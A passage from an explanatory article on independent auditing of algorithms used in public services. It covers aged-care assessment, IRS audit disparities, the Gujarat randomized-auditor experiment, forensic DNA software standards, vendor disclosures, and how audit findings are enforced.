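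Senators also argued that the algorithms frequently underestimate people's needs. The committee heard from many people with direct experience, but inquiry witnesses, like people who request reviews, are not a random sample. Rae's reply was mainly about money and capacity. He said Labor had doubled the aged-care budget to A$44 billion and blamed underspending on providers that had expanded too slowly.

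The government can also point to shorter waits. By 30 June 2026, applicants with medium priority waited five to six months for funding, down from eight to nine, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). Shorter waits help applicants, but they don't show whether people have the right funding level or priority. A tool that put everyone one level too low could shorten the queue because the same money would cover more people.

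The Australian National Audit Office has yet to examine any of this. Its *Aged Care Single Assessment System* lists the subject only as a potential audit.

### What researchers found inside the US tax agency

By contrast, outsiders studying the American tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), worked with the agency's own data and measured results. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race or use race to choose whom to audit. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023), university researchers and Treasury staff together analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

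There is a range because the team had to estimate each taxpayer's chance of being Black from names and neighbourhoods, and then calculated the gap in two ways. Suppose the IRS audits 2% of 1,000 people who each have an 80% chance of being Black, and 1% of another 1,000 who each have a 20% chance. The first method counts each person in the first group as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one, and reverses those weights for the second group. This gives audit rates of 1.8% for Black taxpayers and 1.2% for others, a ratio of 1.5. The second method plots each group's audit rate against its members' chance of being Black, draws a straight line through the two points, and extends it to 100% and 0%. This gives rates of 2.33% and 0.67%, a ratio of 3.5.

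The first method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated chance of being Black. The second overstates it if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated chance of being Black are audited more often. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked the conditions against voter records that state people's race.

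Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. The team used results from IRS audits of randomly chosen returns to simulate other ways of selecting claimants. Choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to more audits of Black claimants. The gap appeared when the simulation selected returns to find wrongly claimed credits, or to avoid audits that found nothing. The choice of objective caused much of the gap, as it did with the American hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness.

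In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's early work supported the finding. That September, he announced a substantial cut in postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some similar credits. With fewer audits, the gap affects fewer people, but the ratio among claimants stays the same unless the IRS also changes how it chooses whom to audit.

The researchers could not have ordered that change, but they had evidence that the agency could check against its own files, and a Senate committee was asking about it. Australia's Ombudsman had stronger legal powers but no comparable measurement. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the IRS had not finished documenting the AI models that help choose returns for its research audits. Those audits provide the random sample that made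 the study's simulations possible, so poor records would make the next outside check harder.

### Why a watchdog needs a list

An auditor can't examine a system without knowing that it exists. Complaints lead watchdogs to systems that people already suspect, such as the IAT, but rarely to software that ranks cases in the background, because the people it ranks low don't know about it.

In February 2023 the New York State Comptroller, whose staff later tested how New York City enforces its hiring law, reported that the city had no effective framework for governing its agencies' use of AI. City law required agencies to report certain tools every year, but agencies had no rules or guidance on how to use them. A yearly list made this way depends on each agency to recognise its own tools and describe them properly.

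A list can also miss algorithms because of how it defines them. Australia's health department insists that the IAT is a rules-based process and not artificial intelligence, HelloCare reports, so an inventory limited to AI would leave out one of the country's most disputed algorithms. Australia's Information Commissioner avoided this problem by searching the law for agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. The commissioner's staff identified 23 and found that they explained their use of automation poorly, according to The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC*. But a search of statutes will miss tools that agencies use without specific authority, which may be the ones that most need checking.

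A useful entry would list the decision the system affects, the law it applies, its objective, the version in use, the number of people it covers each year, whether staff can override it, and the date and result of the last test. An auditor can use the number of people covered to start with the largest systems or draw a random sample of them. Listing the law would have helped Australia's job seekers. The software stayed the same in 2022 partly because of a mistaken assumption that the officials who drafted the new law knew how the system worked. An entry linking the system to the section they were amending would have given them a reason to check it.

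## How can reviewers be kept independent and their findings acted on?

In many audit markets, the organisation under review chooses and pays the auditor. Meta, for example, proposed and paid Guidehouse, though the Justice Department had to agree to the choice. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and other clients may hear about it. The client can also limit the review by deciding which product the auditor sees, which questions it asks and who may read the answers.

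*Outsider Oversight*, the 2022 paper on third-party audits, gives the example of HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates and commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to the paper, the audit covered the documentation for one assessment and did not independently test HireVue's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

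*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system. A narrow audit can do this even when every statement in its report is true, if readers take the report as a verdict on the whole product. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed 100% accuracy for every demographic group, citing a civil liberties group's test method. That claim had no bearing on whether Clearview had obtained its photographs lawfully.

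### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Under the original rules, each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

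Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Of the 473 plants in their study, 233 drew the new rules by lot for two years and 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
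2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

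The team also re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. This table shows how many readings for particulates (dust and soot) fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but 59% of re-checks exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 44% of re-checks exceeded the limits, and auditors had reported roughly two-thirds of these violations as compliant. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

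Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punishes extreme violations most harshly. In the year before the study, the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

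The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction roughly halved, to 0.11 standard deviations, and was only borderline significant. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had records of violations. The evidence that reporting became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much pollution fell.

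The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them all together. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect.

Reform took several more years. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the revised scheme requires auditors to be assigned at random.

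### How far does this carry over to software?

The conflict of interest also occurs outside Gujarat. *Outsider Oversight* cites research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories, inspectors were also more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

Re-checks may even work better for software than for factories. A factory's emissions change from one week to the next, so an honest auditor and an honest re-checker can get different readings. If an operator stores its software's decisions, a second reviewer can repeat the same test on the same records. If an overseer re-checks a random 20% of reports, an auditor who falsifies three has a 49% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8³), and one who falsifies ten has an 89% chance.

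Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, but nobody has an equivalent number for a fair allocation of home care. Someone re-checking an audit of the American hospital software could confirm every figure and still miss that cost was the wrong target.

Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 firms producing New York's hiring audits. Where few firms have the expertise, a regulator may have to choose the auditor instead of assigning one at random.

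Factories had a reason to clean up because the regulator could punish them, but manufacturers complained that it had never done anything with the audit reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), a court ordered the regulator in 2010 to make meaningful use of the reports. If enforcement is as weak as New York's, honest audits of hiring software might change very little.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with software auditors. A regulator could run one by randomly assigning auditors to half of a group of operators and re-checking reports from both halves.

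### Who should oversee the auditors?

*Outsider Oversight* proposes an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The board would set standards and discipline auditors who broke them, and could bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. According to the paper, having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund, would have significant benefits.

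Auditors would need training and accreditation. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more consistent. The evidence for government licensing is mixed, and licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. *Outsider Oversight* therefore proposes accreditation instead, open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

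Accredited auditors would have access to the systems they review. Researchers who now collect data without a company's consent risk legal threats, such as the cease-and-desist letter that Facebook sent to a team studying its advertisements. The public could also report harm to a national incident database, which would help auditors decide where to look. But audits can't depend on complaints alone, because some groups complain less than others about the same problem.

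Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want accreditation and a body to oversee auditors, but their paper concerns the safety and security practices of companies that build the most capable AI models. An auditor would examine, for instance, whether criminals could steal a model or use it for cyberattacks. The paper largely leaves out questions such as whether a hospital's software ranks patients fairly.

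The paper defines four assurance levels based on how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The idea would also suit allocation systems. In a basic review of the care agency, reviewers might rely on the agency's documents. In a more thorough review, they would recompute decisions from its case files, and in a stronger one still, they would visit applicants to check that the files are right. A label showing which type of review was done would make audit-washing harder.

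The two papers differ most on how to handle auditors' financial conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit jobs and AI companies. They say that alternatives to payment by the client urgently need exploring, but their summary does not commit to one. The Gujarat study suggests that disclosure alone is a weak remedy, because everyone there knew that plants paid their auditors, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and so might gain work if AI audits become more common.

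### When an audit meets the standard and still falls short

An independent auditor still needs a good standard to audit against. Jin and colleagues studied a standard for software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. The software calculates how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits, although the laboratories are checking their own use of it.

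The team compared five public reports on STRmix, a leading program, with ASB 018, an American standard from 2020. All five could count as compliant on a deliberately lenient reading. Only one laboratory claimed to have followed the standard, and three of the reports predate it. The study therefore shows what the standard would permit but doesn't show how laboratories responded to it.

Before running the program, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample. Two of the audits gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. A New York City audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the results pointed away from a true contributor.

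Maryland's audit found that the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of tests. It described the software's performance as "expected" but had not set a maximum acceptable rate. None of the five audits used such failures to rule out any type of sample.

Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates of the number of people, and a laboratory can do both with very little testing. This matters in court, because at least one American judge has counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence. (Two of the study's authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software.)

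A better standard would state in advance the test and the consequence of failing it. For the care agency, it might require clinicians to reassess 200 randomly chosen applicants, and forbid using the model for any condition where its estimated hours are wrong by more than one hour on average.

### What companies disclose, and what interviews can find

Public agencies often rely on what vendors tell them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed "FactSheets", questionnaires that American state and local governments use to ask vendors about their AI products. Vendors generally explained their product's purpose well. But 21 of the FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. None of the reported evaluations used public data that would let others repeat the test.

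Vendors told the researchers that competitors could obtain their answers through public records requests. Some vendors could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. The researchers advise governments to use the questionnaire to start a conversation, and not to certify a product on the vendor's answers alone.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a more thorough review. The reviewer interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, collects data and code, and grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The overall result can also be that the reviewer had too little access to reach a conclusion, so a company can't pass by default if it refuses access.

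The team tried the method on two systems. One was a private firm's tool for labelling documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. Managers had pushed for it partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI, and its designer described it as "something that no one was asking for". The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. A member of the agency's staff wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

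These discoveries are useful, and a test of accuracy alone would probably have missed them, but they are weak evidence for the method. The researchers applied a method they had designed themselves, collected no data on either system's results and interviewed nobody who had applied for housing. Six outside experts were mostly positive, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such a review. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the research.

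### What makes a finding count?

An operator can accept a finding and still do nothing. Britain's liver service left agreed changes undone for more than five years, according to PSC Support. A law or contract could prevent this by setting out in advance what must happen after a review. For the care agency, with invented deadlines, the steps might be:

1. The reviewer sends the agency a draft. The agency has two weeks to correct factual errors, but can't change the conclusions or stop publication.
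2. The reviewer publishes the report in a public register, without personal data or trade secrets.
3. Within a month, the agency publishes what it will change and by when, or explains why it won't.
4. After three months, a reviewer repeats any failed test on new cases.
5. If the system fails again, a regulator suspends it.
6. The agency identifies the people who lost out and offers them a remedy.

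The evidence on whether publishing findings helps is mixed. *Outsider Oversight* cites one study in which compulsory disclosure of food inspection results improved compliance, and others in which similar schemes had no effect. One compromise is the American accounting board's rule, which keeps defects found in an audit firm's work private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives the firm a good reason to act, but it would be a poor rule for errors in decisions about people, because they can't challenge mistakes they haven't been told about.

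Reviewers should repeat audits to check whether operators have fixed the problems they promised to fix. Recurring audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop. Each new audit should use new cases, because an operator could otherwise fix only the ones the reviewer had already examined. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, for example after a major software change.

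Whoever has the power to suspend a system also needs a safe alternative. For example, donated livers can't be stored until engineers repair a patient ranking, so the operator should test a simpler fallback rule in advance.

Mistakes by optimisation models are harder to remedy than mistakes in ordinary decisions, because helping one person often means less for another. Suppose the care agency discovers that B needed four hours of care, not five. The best plan would then have served A and B, but the agency served B and C. It owes A six hours of care. If it took those hours from C or from next week's applicants, other people would lose care because of its mistake. A separate fund should therefore pay for A's care. Agencies can do this. Australia's employment department, for example, began compensating job seekers whose payments its software had unlawfully cancelled.

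### Cost, secrecy, privacy and gaming

*Outsider Oversight* cites a study which found that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million each on complying with the financial reporting rules that followed Enron. A small care agency could not afford anything similar, but it could share the cost of audits with others. If 50 agencies paid into a fund that audited ten of them each year, chosen at random, at $20,000 per audit, each agency would pay $4,000 a year and have a 67% chance of at least one audit within five years. A regulator could examine the largest systems more often. A low price can mean incomplete work, however, and Gujarat's audits were cheap partly because auditors skipped the measurements.

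Companies also worry about trade secrets. The vendors in the FactSheet study feared publication, which is a reason to give reviewers more information than the public gets. *Outsider Oversight* found that every established audit system it surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential material. In NIST's facial recognition tests, companies run their models through a special interface, so they don't have to reveal how the models work. A confidentiality agreement can protect a company's code, but it should not cover the reviewer's conclusions.

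Privacy is a harder objection, because a reviewer may need health records or information about race. Reviewers can work on the operator's premises with names removed and publish only totals, and they can lose accreditation for a leak. But a total for a group as small as three people may still identify them, and adding noise to the figures makes them less accurate, as it did with Meta's data. Some companies have used privacy claims to interrupt outside research, so a court or oversight board should decide how much protection is necessary.

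Finally, operators can prepare for a review. At 205 English hospitals, patients rated the wards as cleaner during periods when inspections took place. Reviewers can reduce this problem by arriving unannounced, keeping their test cases secret and examining decisions the operator has already made. An overseer with many reports can also look for results that cluster just within a limit, such as impact ratios slightly above 0.8. A cluster alone does not prove dishonesty, because operators may have honestly aimed for the limit. In Gujarat, only the re-checks ruled out that explanation.
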